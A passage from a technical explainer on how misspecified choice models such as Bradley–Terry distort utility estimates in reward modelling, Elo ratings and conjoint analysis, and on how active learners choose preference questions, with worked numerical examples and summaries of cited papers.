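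They also measured it on real preference data. They trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested all four models on UltraFeedback pairs that another reward model had relabelled. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with 82% of the labels, compared with 78% for the one trained on SHP, 75% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 74% for HH-RLHF. The last two datasets had much lower connectivity to the test pairs than the other two. This suggests that poor coverage matters in practice, but the experiment can't show whether the lower agreement came from imprecise estimates or from a wrong model. A linear reward model almost certainly leaves out things people care about, and the annotators of different datasets may have wanted different things.

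### Three options in a circle

Now suppose people pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, but A over C only 40% of the time. Their preferences run in a circle, so no utilities can match all three figures. The fit depends on how often each pair occurs:

| Shares of A–B, B–C and A–C | Fitted utilities of A, B and C | Predicted A over B | Predicted B over C | Predicted A over C |
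|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45 / 45 / 10 | 0.22, 0, −0.22 | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| 10 / 10 / 80 | −0.17, 0, 0.17 | 46% | 46% | 42% |
| True probabilities | none | 60% | 60% | 40% |

When A–B, B–C and A–C comparisons occur equally often, the fit treats the three options as equally good. If only A–B and B–C occur equally often, the fit ranks A first and C last when A–C comparisons make up less than a third of the dataset, and reverses the order when they make up more.

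The condition that determines these numbers comes from setting the derivative of the loss with respect to each utility to zero. For every option i,

Σ w(i,j) p(i,j) = Σ w(i,j) q(i,j)

where the sums run over the option's rivals j. In other words, the fitted model predicts the right total number of wins for each option. Take a thousand comparisons in the proportions 45/45/10. A wins 270 of its 450 comparisons with B and 40 of its 100 with C, which makes 310. The fitted model predicts about 249 wins against B and 61 against C, which also makes 310. The total is right even though both parts are wrong, so a test for misfit has to look at pairs or groups of pairs instead of each option's overall record.

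Utilities that fit the dataset better can also be worse for later use. In the 45/45/10 dataset, equal utilities would give an average divergence of 0.020. The fitted utilities lower this to 0.013 by predicting the two common pairs more accurately, but they make a large error on A–C. Suppose the three pairs will matter equally when someone uses the result, so the target distribution gives them equal weight. With those weights, the fitted utilities have an average divergence of 0.032, and equal utilities would have been better. Collecting more answers in the same proportions would not help.

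### Why this happens with any wrong model

The circular example is a special case of a general result. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) studies the Elo system for rating chess players, which adjusts both players' ratings slightly after each game. On average, the ratings settle at the values a Bradley–Terry fit would give. The paper proves that if no set of utilities matches the true win probabilities, the final ratings depend on how often each pair plays, with at least two mixes of pairs giving different ratings.

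Their proof uses datasets in which the compared pairs form a chain or a tree, with no loops. The fit can then match every pair in the data exactly, and the gap between two distant options is the sum of the gaps along the path between them. In the circular example, each 60% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41. Three researchers who each leave out one pair get three different orders:

| Pairs asked about | Fitted order |
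|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C |
| B–C and A–C | B, C, A |
| A–C and A–B | C, A, B |

Each option comes first once, although all three researchers study the same people and reproduce their own data perfectly.

In datasets for AI assistants, the shares of the pairs usually can't vary this freely. An assistant writes both answers to a request, so how often a pair occurs depends on how often the assistant writes each answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) shows that the fitted utilities still depend on these frequencies. If the best-fitting utilities get even one pair wrong, there is another assistant that writes the same answers at different frequencies and leads to different utilities.

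The proof relies on the condition about total wins. With pairs drawn this way, the fitted model must match each answer's true win rate against a random answer from the assistant. Suppose the model predicts that A beats B half the time, but A actually wins 60% of the time. If the assistant starts to write B more often, A's true win rate against a random answer exceeds the rate the old utilities predict, so those utilities no longer satisfy the condition.

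In the circular example, suppose the assistant writes B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each. The shares of the three pairs become 40/40/20, and the fit puts A 0.10 above B and B 0.10 above C, although nobody's preferences have changed. The same happens if the assistant has four equally likely answers, two of which are paraphrases of B.

Munos and colleagues point out that training changes which answers the assistant writes, so a reward model from one round of training no longer matches the data of the next. Direct preference optimisation trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same Bradley–Terry loss and is also sensitive to pair counts.

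The result depends on the mix because the model has to summarise each answer in one number. Munos and colleagues contrast this with a model that takes both answers as input and predicts the choice between them. With unlimited data and enough flexibility, such a model recovers the true choice probability for every pair that occurs, however rarely, but it doesn't assign a utility to each answer.

### Wrong orders without a circle

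A fit can get the order wrong even when people's preferences have a clear order. The person in the earlier example picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 60%. The order is clearly A, B, C, although no utilities match all three figures. If each pair makes up an equal share of the dataset, the fit finds the right order, with a utility gap of about 0.46 between A and B and between B and C.

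Now suppose 45% of the comparisons are between A and B, 45% between A and C, and only 10% between B and C. The fit then puts C about 0.08 above B, although the person picks B over C 73% of the time. Most of the evidence about B and C comes from their comparisons with A, and B loses those more often than C does. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) warn in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that Elo ratings can give inconsistent orders when match-ups are chosen arbitrarily, even for data with a true order.

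Real choices often depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Tang and colleagues tested it on seven datasets of results from games and sports, including chess and tennis, and on human votes between language models in Chatbot Arena. They rejected Bradley–Terry on all eight datasets. However, the Arena data averaged about 23,000 comparisons per language model, and with that much data even a trivial misfit can be statistically significant.

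The prediction results show more clearly how much the misfit matters. On the Arena votes, Elo had an average loss of 0.661. A method that estimated a separate win rate for each pair of language models had a loss of 0.662, and predicting even odds for every vote would give 0.693. Elo or a closely related method also did best on the six datasets with thousands of players and few games per pair. More flexible methods did better on data from the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 players and thousands of games for each.

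Tang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. A flexible method can represent preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can't, but it has more parameters to estimate. With few games per pair, the estimation error outweighs the benefit, so a wrong model can be the most accurate one available. But each method had to predict the next match in the same stream of matches, so these results don't show how well the ratings would predict a different mix of pairs.

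### When the fitted order equals the Borda order

If a researcher draws both options in each pair independently from one distribution, the fit ranks the options by their Borda scores, the win rates against a random rival mentioned earlier. Halpern and colleagues derive this from the condition about total wins. If π(j) is the probability of drawing option j, the condition becomes

Borda score of i = Σ π(j) σ(u(i) − u(j))

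where σ is the logistic function and a comparison of an option with itself counts as half a win. The right-hand side is an increasing function of u(i), and it is the same function for every option because all of them face the same rivals. A higher Borda score therefore always means a higher fitted utility. Zermelo already had this equation in 1929, though he assumed that the model was correct. The result about the order doesn't need that assumption.

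By the theorem, the fit produces the Borda order, but that order depends on how common each option is in the dataset. In the circular example, all three options score 50% if they are equally common. When B makes up half of the answers, A scores 52.5%, B 50% and C 47.5%.

The theorem no longer applies if some options are compared mostly with strong alternatives and others mostly with weak ones. In HH-RLHF, for example, the replies in the second batch had already been selected as the best of several, so on average a reply there was compared with a stronger alternative than a reply in the first batch. A correct choice model would adjust for this difference, but a wrong one can adjust too much or too little, and no single ranking by win rate describes the result.

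The theorem also assumes that each option's utility can be fitted separately. Halpern and colleagues describe what can go wrong when a reward model must instead compute utilities from features. In 2024, Ge and colleagues proved that if the utility is a weighted sum of features, the fitted model can rank one answer below another even though every annotator prefers the first. Later work extended this result to richer classes of reward models.

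A model that scores answers by length alone shows how this can happen. If the longer answer wins most comparisons in the dataset, the fit gives length a positive weight. The model then ranks a long, wrong answer above a short, correct one, even if every annotator who compared the two chose the short one, because that pair is only one of many that determine the weight. Halpern and colleagues note that the fit always respects unanimous preferences if each answer has its own freely fitted utility and all answers are compared with the same rivals.

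Developers can also change how answers are ranked when they prepare the data, before fitting a model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many take a majority vote among several annotators and record only the winner of each pair. The fitted model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, so a 51% win counts as much as a 99% win.

### Order without scale

Some uses depend only on the order of the utilities. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't have to predict choice probabilities if it is used to pick the best of several answers. Any increasing transformation of the true utilities gives the same pick.

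A Bradley–Terry fit can rank options correctly even when the noise in people's choices isn't logistic. If the chance of picking the better option depends only on the utility gap and rises with it, the better of two options has a higher win rate against every rival. When all options face the same rivals, it also has a higher Borda score, and so a higher fitted utility. This holds for people who misclick on 5% of questions, because they still pick the better option more often when the gap is larger. The argument fails for circular preferences, near-duplicates on a menu or annotators with opposite tastes, where no single curve relates utility gaps to choices.

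Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for reward models with limited data. If a model's order agrees with almost all of the annotators' choices, it will probably agree with the true order too. When the failure probability and error parameter in their theorem are both 0.1, the model must match 99% of the choices. Cui and colleagues' reward model, for example, matched only about 67% of people's choices, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

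The scale of the utilities matters as soon as a developer trains an assistant on them. Halpern and colleagues give the solution to the standard training problem, including the penalty for straying from the original behaviour:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(k × utility)

The number k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose the assistant originally wrote A, B and C equally often and k is 10. With the utilities from the 45/45/10 dataset, it ends up writing A 89% of the time and C 1% of the time. With the utilities from the 10/10/80 dataset, it ends up writing C 82% of the time and A 3% of the time. Small differences between fitted utilities can therefore cause large differences in behaviour. Halving the 45/45/10 utilities would leave their order unchanged but lower A's share from 89% to 69%.

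Scale also affects choices that involve chance. Munos and colleagues use an example with three answers whose utilities are 0, 0.69 and 2.20. An assistant could always give the middle answer, or it could give the best answer a third of the time and the worst otherwise. The mixture has the higher average utility, 0.73 against 0.69. If people misclick on 5% of questions, and the dataset compares the middle and best answers only with the worst, the fitted utilities are 0, 0.62 and 1.82. The order is still right, but the mixture's average falls to 0.61, so the middle answer wrongly looks better.

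### How large can the error be?

A general bound on the error requires true utilities to compare the estimates with, and a person with circular preferences has none. Hong and colleagues assume that the person has true reward parameters and that only the model of the person's behaviour is wrong. Their theorems are about demonstrations, such as someone steering a vehicle, rather than answers to questions about pairs. Each observation is an action in a situation, and the mix of situations that the person visits plays the role of the comparison distribution.

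Their negative theorem, mentioned earlier, applies to any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite dataset. Even if the model must closely match the person's behaviour in every situation and for every reward, there is a possible person for whom the squared error exceeds half of the largest squared distance between any two parameter values. The recorded actions are the ones this person was most likely to take, so the error doesn't depend on unlikely data.

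Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person choosing a number between 0 and 1. The person's reward parameter is close to 0, so they prefer low numbers, but they greatly overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The dataset consists of one choice, the number 1. A learner who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the parameter is close to 1, which is as wrong as possible. The interval can be so narrow that the person almost never chooses from it, which keeps their overall behaviour close to what noisy rationality predicts.

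This construction doesn't work for a question with two possible answers, because there is no narrow interval to which the deviation can be confined. If a person becomes much more likely to pick A, their probability of picking A on that question will differ measurably from the assumed one.

The positive theorem limits the expected squared error to 2/c times the model error, which is the divergence at the true reward, averaged over the situations that the person visits. The constant c comes from strong log-concavity, the condition that the log-probability of an action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c.

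With unlimited data, the assumed model's average loss at the true parameters is the entropy plus the model error. No parameters can bring the loss below the entropy, so the loss at the true parameters exceeds the loss at the fitted ones by at most the model error. Under the curvature condition, the loss rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the fitted parameters. The squared distance between the true and fitted parameters therefore can't exceed 2/c times the model error. Hong and colleagues impose the curvature condition on both the person's behaviour and the assumed model, but this version of the argument needs it only for the assumed model.

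The same reasoning works for a single Bradley–Terry comparison, where the curvature is q(1 − q). Consider again the person who misclicks on 5% of questions:

| True gap | Fitted gap | Model error | Squared error of the gap | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.0013 | 0.013 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 2.82 | 0.071 | 4.7 | 21 |

The limit is almost exact for the small gap but too loose to be useful for the large one. The curvature falls from about 0.20 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at a gap of 5, because the probability of a near-certain choice barely changes when the utility does. So a model that predicts choices quite well can still give wrong estimates of strong preferences.

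Strong log-concavity is harder to satisfy when there are many parameters. The theorem requires the condition to hold for each observation separately, but it can't, because a comparison of A and B has no curvature with respect to C's utility. It can hold on average over a dataset that links all the options, and c then plays much the same role as Pukdee and colleagues' connectivity degree. Neural reward models don't satisfy the condition in general, because their loss isn't a bowl-shaped function of the network's weights.

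It can also fail in simple planning problems. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The parameter of a person who goes up could be in either range, so a slight change in the assumed model may be enough to switch the estimate from one range to the other.

Hong and colleagues also derived upper limits on the model error for two biases, short-sightedness and false beliefs about the consequences of actions. Both limits are proportional to the size of the bias, but the constants are very large. In their grid experiments, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and a discount factor of 0.98, the constant for false beliefs is 100,000. The model error therefore goes to zero as the bias does, but the limits are too large to be useful for a realistic bias.

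The experiments are therefore better evidence about the errors to expect in practice. In the grid experiments, a simulated person chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a more distant goal, with a 30% chance of slipping in an unintended direction at each step. Hong and colleagues made the person underestimate the chance of slipping or discount the future too heavily, then inferred the value of the goal assuming the person was noisily rational. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the choice model. They found the same pattern in a lunar landing game, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad. The pattern also held for simulated players who were still learning that game.

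In the test with real people, ten players tried to land the craft, and the researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled play. Many of the players misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank.

This supports the idea that better models of people lead to better estimates of what they want, but the test was favourable. The assumed model moved directly towards the right answer, whereas a researcher improving a model doesn't know which direction that is. Each experiment also had only one unknown parameter, so there was no risk that the data would leave some combination of parameters almost undetermined. That is the main danger when a reward model has to learn many features from a limited mix of comparisons.

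## How does an active learner choose its next question?

An active learner scores the questions it could ask, asks the highest-scoring one, and uses the answer to score the questions again. Some scoring rules favour questions whose answers are hard to predict, while others favour questions that should rule out many possible utilities. Every rule needs a choice model to predict how people will answer, so the model affects both which questions people see and what the learner infers from their answers.

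### The basic loop

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a typical active learner. A person watches two or more ways in which a robot could carry out a task and picks the best one. The utility of each is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the learner has to find the weights. It starts with a prior over the possible weights and repeats three steps:

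1. Score each candidate question, using the current distribution over the weights.
2. Ask the question with the highest score.
3. Update the distribution with Bayes' rule.

The exact update is usually too hard to calculate, so the learner works with a sample of weights from the distribution. Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 random questions and searched them for the best one at each step.

Ideally, the learner would plan the whole series of questions at once, but this is computationally intractable in general. Most active learners are greedy, which means they choose each question as if it were the last.

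### Close calls

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. When each question is a choice between two options, this is the pair where the predicted probability of choosing either option is closest to 50%. Marketing researchers have used a related rule, utility balance, which pairs options with nearly equal estimated utilities.

An answer can be hard to predict because the learner doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person has no clear preference. Suppose the learner thinks someone is equally likely to prefer short answers or long ones. It can ask them to choose between the short vinegar recipe and the long explanation, or between the recipe and a paraphrase of it:

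| | Recipe or explanation | Recipe or paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Utility gap if they prefer short answers | +2 | 0 |
| Utility gap if they prefer long answers | −2 | 0 |
| Predicted chance of choosing the recipe | 50% | 50% |
| Expected information gain | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |

Uncertainty sampling gives the same score to two questions, one comparing the recipe with the explanation and the other comparing the recipe with its paraphrase. But only the first can teach the learner about the person's taste, because a click on the recipe over the explanation is evidence that the person likes short answers.

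Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, tested a rule that looks only for the question with the least predictable answer. It performed poorly on an artificial sorting task with a block of noisy examples on the boundary between two categories. On many real datasets it did as well as their own method, which they attribute to those datasets having little noise. People's choices are often noisy, so this weakness is likely to matter more when the learner asks about preferences.

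### Expected information gain

Expected information gain is how much an answer is expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty about the utilities. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy (H), which appeared earlier as the part of the loss that remains even with perfect predictions. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

In the example, the learner starts with 50/50 odds that the person prefers short answers, which is an entropy of one bit. If the person picks the recipe over the explanation, the probability rises to 88% and the entropy falls to 0.53 bits. If they pick the explanation, the probability falls to 12% and the entropy is again 0.53 bits. The expected information gain is therefore 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 bits. A choice between the recipe and its paraphrase leaves the odds at 50/50, so the gain is zero.

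Houlsby and colleagues calculate the same quantity from the predicted answers:

expected gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction under each hypothesis)

For a question comparing the recipe with the explanation, the average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of one bit. The two hypotheses each give a different answer an 88% chance, so the entropy under each is only 0.53 bits, and the expected information gain is 0.47 bits. For a question comparing the recipe with its paraphrase, both hypotheses give each answer a 50% chance. The entropy is then one bit both for the average prediction and under each hypothesis, so the expected information gain is zero.

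The rule therefore favours questions on which the hypotheses make confident but conflicting predictions. Houlsby and colleagues named it Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. This form is also quicker to compute, because the learner doesn't have to update its distribution for every possible answer to every candidate question.

The value of a question changes as answers come in. After one click on the recipe, asking the same question again is worth 0.21 bits, down from 0.47, because the learner can predict the answer fairly well. After a second click on the recipe, a third question is worth just under 0.04 bits. But if the second click is on the explanation, the odds return to 50/50 and the question is worth 0.47 bits again.

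Bıyık and colleagues found that people notice the difference between scoring rules. They compared expected information gain with volume removal, a popular rule in robotics that can give its highest score to a choice between identical options. In one of their examples, a robot has only the information that someone's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal selects a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which look the same to the person.

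In one study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. For each task, a person answered 15 questions chosen by each selection rule, in random order. People rated the questions chosen by expected information gain as easier. In both simulations, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from their answers to these questions.

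### Where the choice model enters

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, write the loop as one equation for updating and one for scoring. The assumed choice model appears in both. In the notation used here, the score is

Σ P(u) × P(answer | question, u) × log₂ [P(u | answer) / P(u)]

where P(u) is the current probability of a set of utilities u, and the sum runs over all such sets and all possible answers. The choice model supplies the probability of each answer, and it also determines how far each answer would shift the learner's beliefs. The learner therefore averages over the answers that the model predicts, which may differ from the answers people would give.

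Even the assumed amount of noise can change which question gets the highest score. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses predict gaps of +1 and −1 for a question about length, and gaps of 5 and 0 for a question about tone. The scores then depend on the rationality parameter β:

| Assumed β | Question about length | Question about tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 3 | 0.72 bits | 0.31 bits |

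The learner asks about tone if it assumes the person clicks carelessly, and about length if it assumes the person clicks carefully. If the assumption is wrong, the learner asks a less useful question and draws too strong or too weak a conclusion from the answer.

In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) consider this dependence on a model unavoidable, because the learner has to reason about answers it hasn't seen. They add that simple heuristics can work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

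### Menus of several options

The same formula works for longer menus if the probabilities come from the multinomial logit model. A choice between two options can provide at most one bit of information, while a choice from a menu of four can provide up to two.

Suppose one of three answers has a utility of 2 and the others have a utility of 0, but the learner doesn't know which one has the higher utility. Asking a person to choose from all three gives the learner 0.62 bits of information about which it is, compared with 0.32 bits for a choice between any two. This assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it can be wrong when some answers are near-duplicates.

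Bıyık and colleagues also let people say that two options are "about equal". They added a minimum noticeable difference to the choice model, and the scoring formula includes "about equal" as one more possible answer. In their simulations, this option reduced the number of wrong answers.

### Stopping and planning ahead

Each question takes up someone's time, so the learner also needs a rule for when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking a question from its expected information gain, and stop when the difference isn't positive for any question. They prove that stopping at that point is better than asking any fixed number of further questions.

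However, the rule can stop too early if the learner can decide after each answer whether to continue. Suppose the burden of each question is equivalent to 0.04 bits. After two clicks on the recipe, a third question is worth slightly less than that, so the learner stops. But there is a 13% chance that the person would have picked the explanation, which would have made a fourth question worth 0.21 bits. On average, the learner would have done better to ask the third question and continue only if the person picked the explanation.

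Greedy selection has a similar weakness, since the best next question may not be the best start to a series. A bound from Bıyık and colleagues implies that a greedy learner can get 90% of the information in the best series by asking about 2.3 times as many questions as that series has. But their proof relies on a theorem about sets of questions, which doesn't fully cover questions that depend on earlier answers.

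*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) shows that greedily maximising information gain, one question at a time, can perform poorly when answers are noisy and the learner only needs to know which group of hypotheses contains the true one. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) trains a neural network to choose questions that maximise the information gained from the whole series.

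### Cutting down the set of possible utilities

Polyhedral methods keep track of which utilities are still consistent with a person's choices. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) presents one for conjoint analysis, in which marketing researchers estimate how much people value a product's features from their choices between products.

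Suppose the utility of an answer depends on a weight for brevity and a weight for detail, each between 0 and 1. The possible combinations form a square. If a person prefers an answer that is one unit briefer to one that is one unit more detailed, the weight for brevity must be larger, which rules out half of the square. Each further choice cuts off another piece. With more features, the remaining region is a many-sided solid, or polyhedron.

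Toubia and colleagues choose questions that cut through the centre of this region, so that each answer is about equally likely and rules out a large part of it. They also cut across the longest axis, because the weights are most uncertain in that direction. For a menu of four products, the method works as follows:

1. Find the centre of the region and its two longest axes.
2. Take the four points where these axes meet the boundary. Each point is a possible set of weights.
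3. For each set of weights, find the product that a person with those weights would like best, within a common budget.

The person's choice shows that they prefer one product to three others, which leaves about a quarter of the region.

A person with weights at the centre of the region would find the four products about equally good, but most people with weights elsewhere in it would have a clear favourite. Choosing from this menu is therefore more like choosing between the recipe and the explanation than between the recipe and its paraphrase.

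The method assumes that people never make mistakes. If that were true, ten questions about pairs could shrink the region of possible weights to about a thousandth of its original size. But someone who makes a mistake on 5% of questions has a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten questions. A single mistake can exclude the person's true weights, and no later answer can bring them back.

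Toubia and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who followed the multinomial logit model, with 16 menus of four products each. They used the polyhedral rule only to choose the questions, and then estimated the weights with a method that allows for noisy choices. The table gives the estimation error relative to the average size of the weights, for people with similar tastes:

| | Accurate answers | Noisy answers |
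|---|---|---|
| Polyhedral questions | 0.42 | 1.03 |
| Random questions | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| Fixed, balanced set of questions | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The polyhedral questions were slightly better than random ones when answers were accurate, and no better when they were noisy.

*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) then added mistakes to the choice model. For example, a person might pick the best of four products 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A choice then makes part of the region of possible utilities more probable without ruling out the rest. In simulations, this improved question selection under the conditions where the original method had been weak, even though the simulated people followed the logit model instead of the new error rule.

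### D-optimal design

D-optimal design chooses questions to make the estimated weights as precise as possible overall. Suppose the utility is a weighted sum of features, and write x for the difference in features between two options. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the method to this version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which one answer provides the Fisher information

q(1 − q) x xᵀ

where q is the probability of choosing the first option. This is a matrix with a row and a column for each feature. Adding the matrices for all the questions and inverting the sum gives the approximate variances and covariances of the estimated weights. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the sum, which minimises the volume of the region that probably contains the true weights.

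Suppose a researcher can ask 100 questions, each about a one-unit difference in either length or politeness, and all the answers are close to 50/50. If 90 questions concern length and 10 concern politeness, the determinant of the information matrix is 22.5 × 2.5, or about 56. The standard errors are 0.21 for length and 0.63 for politeness. With 50 questions about each feature, the determinant rises to 156 and both standard errors are 0.28. Other criteria summarize the matrix differently. E-optimal design, for example, focuses on the least precisely estimated combination of weights.

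The information from a longer menu depends on how much the options' features vary, with each option weighted by its probability of being chosen. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification* (2026) uses a theorem showing that a D-optimal design never needs more than d(d + 1)/2 different menus, where d is the number of features. With ten features, 55 menus are enough, though the researcher may have to repeat some many times.

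Choosing the most informative question is difficult because q depends on the weights the researcher is trying to estimate. Suppose length is the only feature. Comparing two answers of equal length produces a perfect tie but gives no information about the weight on length. The most informative pair has a utility gap of about 2.4, at which people choose the better option 92% of the time. That gap requires a length difference of 2.4 units if the weight is 1, but only 1.2 units if the weight is 2.

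One solution is to design the questions using the current estimate of the weights, then recalculate the design as answers arrive. Rainforth and colleagues object that this ignores the estimate's uncertainty. A common alternative, described in *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (2026), is to average over a prior. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) avoids the problem by using a matrix that depends only on the questions.

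Sloman and colleagues point out that for ordinary linear regression with a known, constant amount of noise, maximising expected information gain is the same as Bayesian D-optimal design. The best questions then don't depend on the answers, so the researcher could plan them in advance. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information in an answer depends on the true utility gap, so earlier answers help the learner choose later questions.

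### What active questions gain when the model is right

Paninski (2005), in *Asymptotic Theory of Information-Theoretic Experimental Design*, proves that with enough answers, choosing questions by expected information gain is never less efficient than drawing them from a fixed distribution, and is usually more so. The proof requires that the true utilities are among the hypotheses and not excluded by the prior, that some question can distinguish them from every alternative, and that the choice probabilities vary smoothly with the utilities.

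Suppose a researcher wants to know how long an answer can get before a person would rather have a short summary. The limit is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 words. Each question asks the person to choose between the summary and an answer of a given length. If the answer is 25 words over the limit, the person chooses the summary 73% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a utility gap of 1. After 100 questions at random lengths, the standard error of the estimated limit is about 16 words. If the learner concentrates the 100 questions near the limit, the standard error falls to about 5 words. Reaching that precision with random lengths would take about 1,000 questions.

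The advantage is greater when people make fewer mistakes. If the person in this example made no mistakes, each question could halve the range, and ten would narrow it from 1,000 words to about one. Ten random questions would leave a range of 167 words on average.

Paninski's theorem does not guarantee an advantage after only a few questions. When there are several weights, the guarantee applies only to their joint precision, measured by the determinant, so the estimate of an individual weight can be less precise than with random questions.

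### Passive and active learning of linear utilities

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, compare a passive learner, which receives random pairs from an unknown distribution, with an active one, which can construct any pair it likes. The utility is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The learner aims either to predict which of two options is better or to estimate the weights. In the table, "yes" means that the number of comparisons needed grows at most polynomially as the number of features and the required accuracy increase:

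| Goal | Noise in the answers | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the better option | None | Yes | Yes |
| Predict the better option | Bradley–Terry | Only for some distributions of pairs | Yes, if a condition limits how common near-ties are |
| Estimate the weights | None | Only for some distributions of pairs | Yes |
| Estimate the weights | Bradley–Terry | Yes, if the pairs vary enough in every combination of features | Yes |

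The passive learner can fail to predict noisy choices because the distribution its questions are drawn from might contain only near-ties, where the options have almost equal utility. Each answer is then almost a coin toss, and the learner may need an enormous number of answers to tell which option is better.

An active learner can also fail to estimate the weights when people make no mistakes. Suppose one answer in every pair is better on every feature. A person who never makes mistakes always picks the better answer, whatever their weights, so their choices don't reveal the weights. Bradley–Terry noise can solve this problem, because how often people pick the better answer reveals the size of the utility gap. But the learner can use this information only if it knows how the noise depends on the gap.

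The active learner constructs its own pairs, so it can avoid uninformative ones. If the answers contain no noise, it repeatedly halves the range of possible weights, much as a polyhedral method does. The number of questions needed for an error of at most ε with m features is proportional to m log₂(√m/ε), which is about 50 for ten features and an error of 0.1.

When the human's answers are noisy, the active learner asks each question many times and uses the majority answer. Ge and colleagues prove that the number of questions is still polynomial under the Bradley–Terry model, but for the same ten features and error of 0.1, their proof requires more than 50,000 repetitions of a single question. A better algorithm might need far fewer.

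The active learner's advantage is largest when people make no mistakes, which is unrealistic. With Bradley–Terry noise and sufficiently varied pairs, both learners can estimate the weights efficiently. The assumption that the active learner can construct any pair is also a strong one for text, because someone would have to write two answers that differ in exactly the required features.

The results also don't isolate the benefit of adapting questions to earlier answers. In the example where one option in each pair is better on every feature, a researcher could get informative choices from a fixed list of more varied pairs.

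## Does adaptive questioning bias estimates even when the choice model is right?

It can, if bias means that estimates are wrong on average over many repetitions of the same study. An active learner chooses each question using earlier answers, which contain random errors, so an early error can affect later questions. In the 2000s, market researchers disagreed about how much this matters. Two of them proved that a widely used rule for picking questions makes estimates too high on average. Three others replied that a researcher who analyses all the answers with the right model can ignore how the questions were chosen. Both claims are correct, because the first is about the average over repeated studies and the second is about how to analyse the answers from one study.

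### Conjoint analysis and balanced questions

In conjoint analysis, market researchers usually assume that a product's utility is the sum of its features' utilities, which they call partworths. If a laptop bag's handle has a partworth of 3 and its mesh pocket a partworth of 2, a bag with both has 5 more units of utility than a bag with neither.

The dispute began with Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a program that made up 37% of Sawtooth Software's sales in 2001. The program first asks people to rate the importance of each feature, then shows them pairs of products and asks how strongly they prefer one to the other on a numerical scale. The usual model treats each answer as the true utility gap plus a random error that averages zero, so it is a straight line rather than the Bradley–Terry curve. The program chooses pairs by utility balance, which favours options with nearly equal estimated utilities.

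Hauser and Toubia (2005) argued in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* that this rule biases partworths upwards, and that the bias is proportionally greater for small partworths than for large ones.

### The proof with two features

Suppose the true partworths are 3 for the handle and 2 for the pocket. The most balanced first question compares a bag with only a handle to a bag with only a pocket. The true gap is 1 in favour of the handle, but the person's answer contains an error of +2 or −2, with equal probability.

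The second question measures one feature directly, by comparing a bag that has it with a bag that has neither. Utility balance picks the feature that looks less valuable after the first answer, because that makes the closer pair. The researcher then works out the other partworth from the first answer. Errors in the second answer average zero, so the table leaves them out:

| | Error of +2 | Error of −2 | Average | Truth |
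|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (handle minus pocket) | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature in the second question | Pocket | Handle | | |
| Estimated partworth of the handle | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Estimated partworth of the pocket | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Both estimates are 1 too high on average. The researcher always measures the feature that looks smaller and adds the observed gap to estimate the other. The size of the observed gap is 3 or 1, which averages 2, although the true gap is 1. If the researcher had decided beforehand to ask about the pocket, the handle's estimate would have been 5 or 1, which averages to the correct value, 3.

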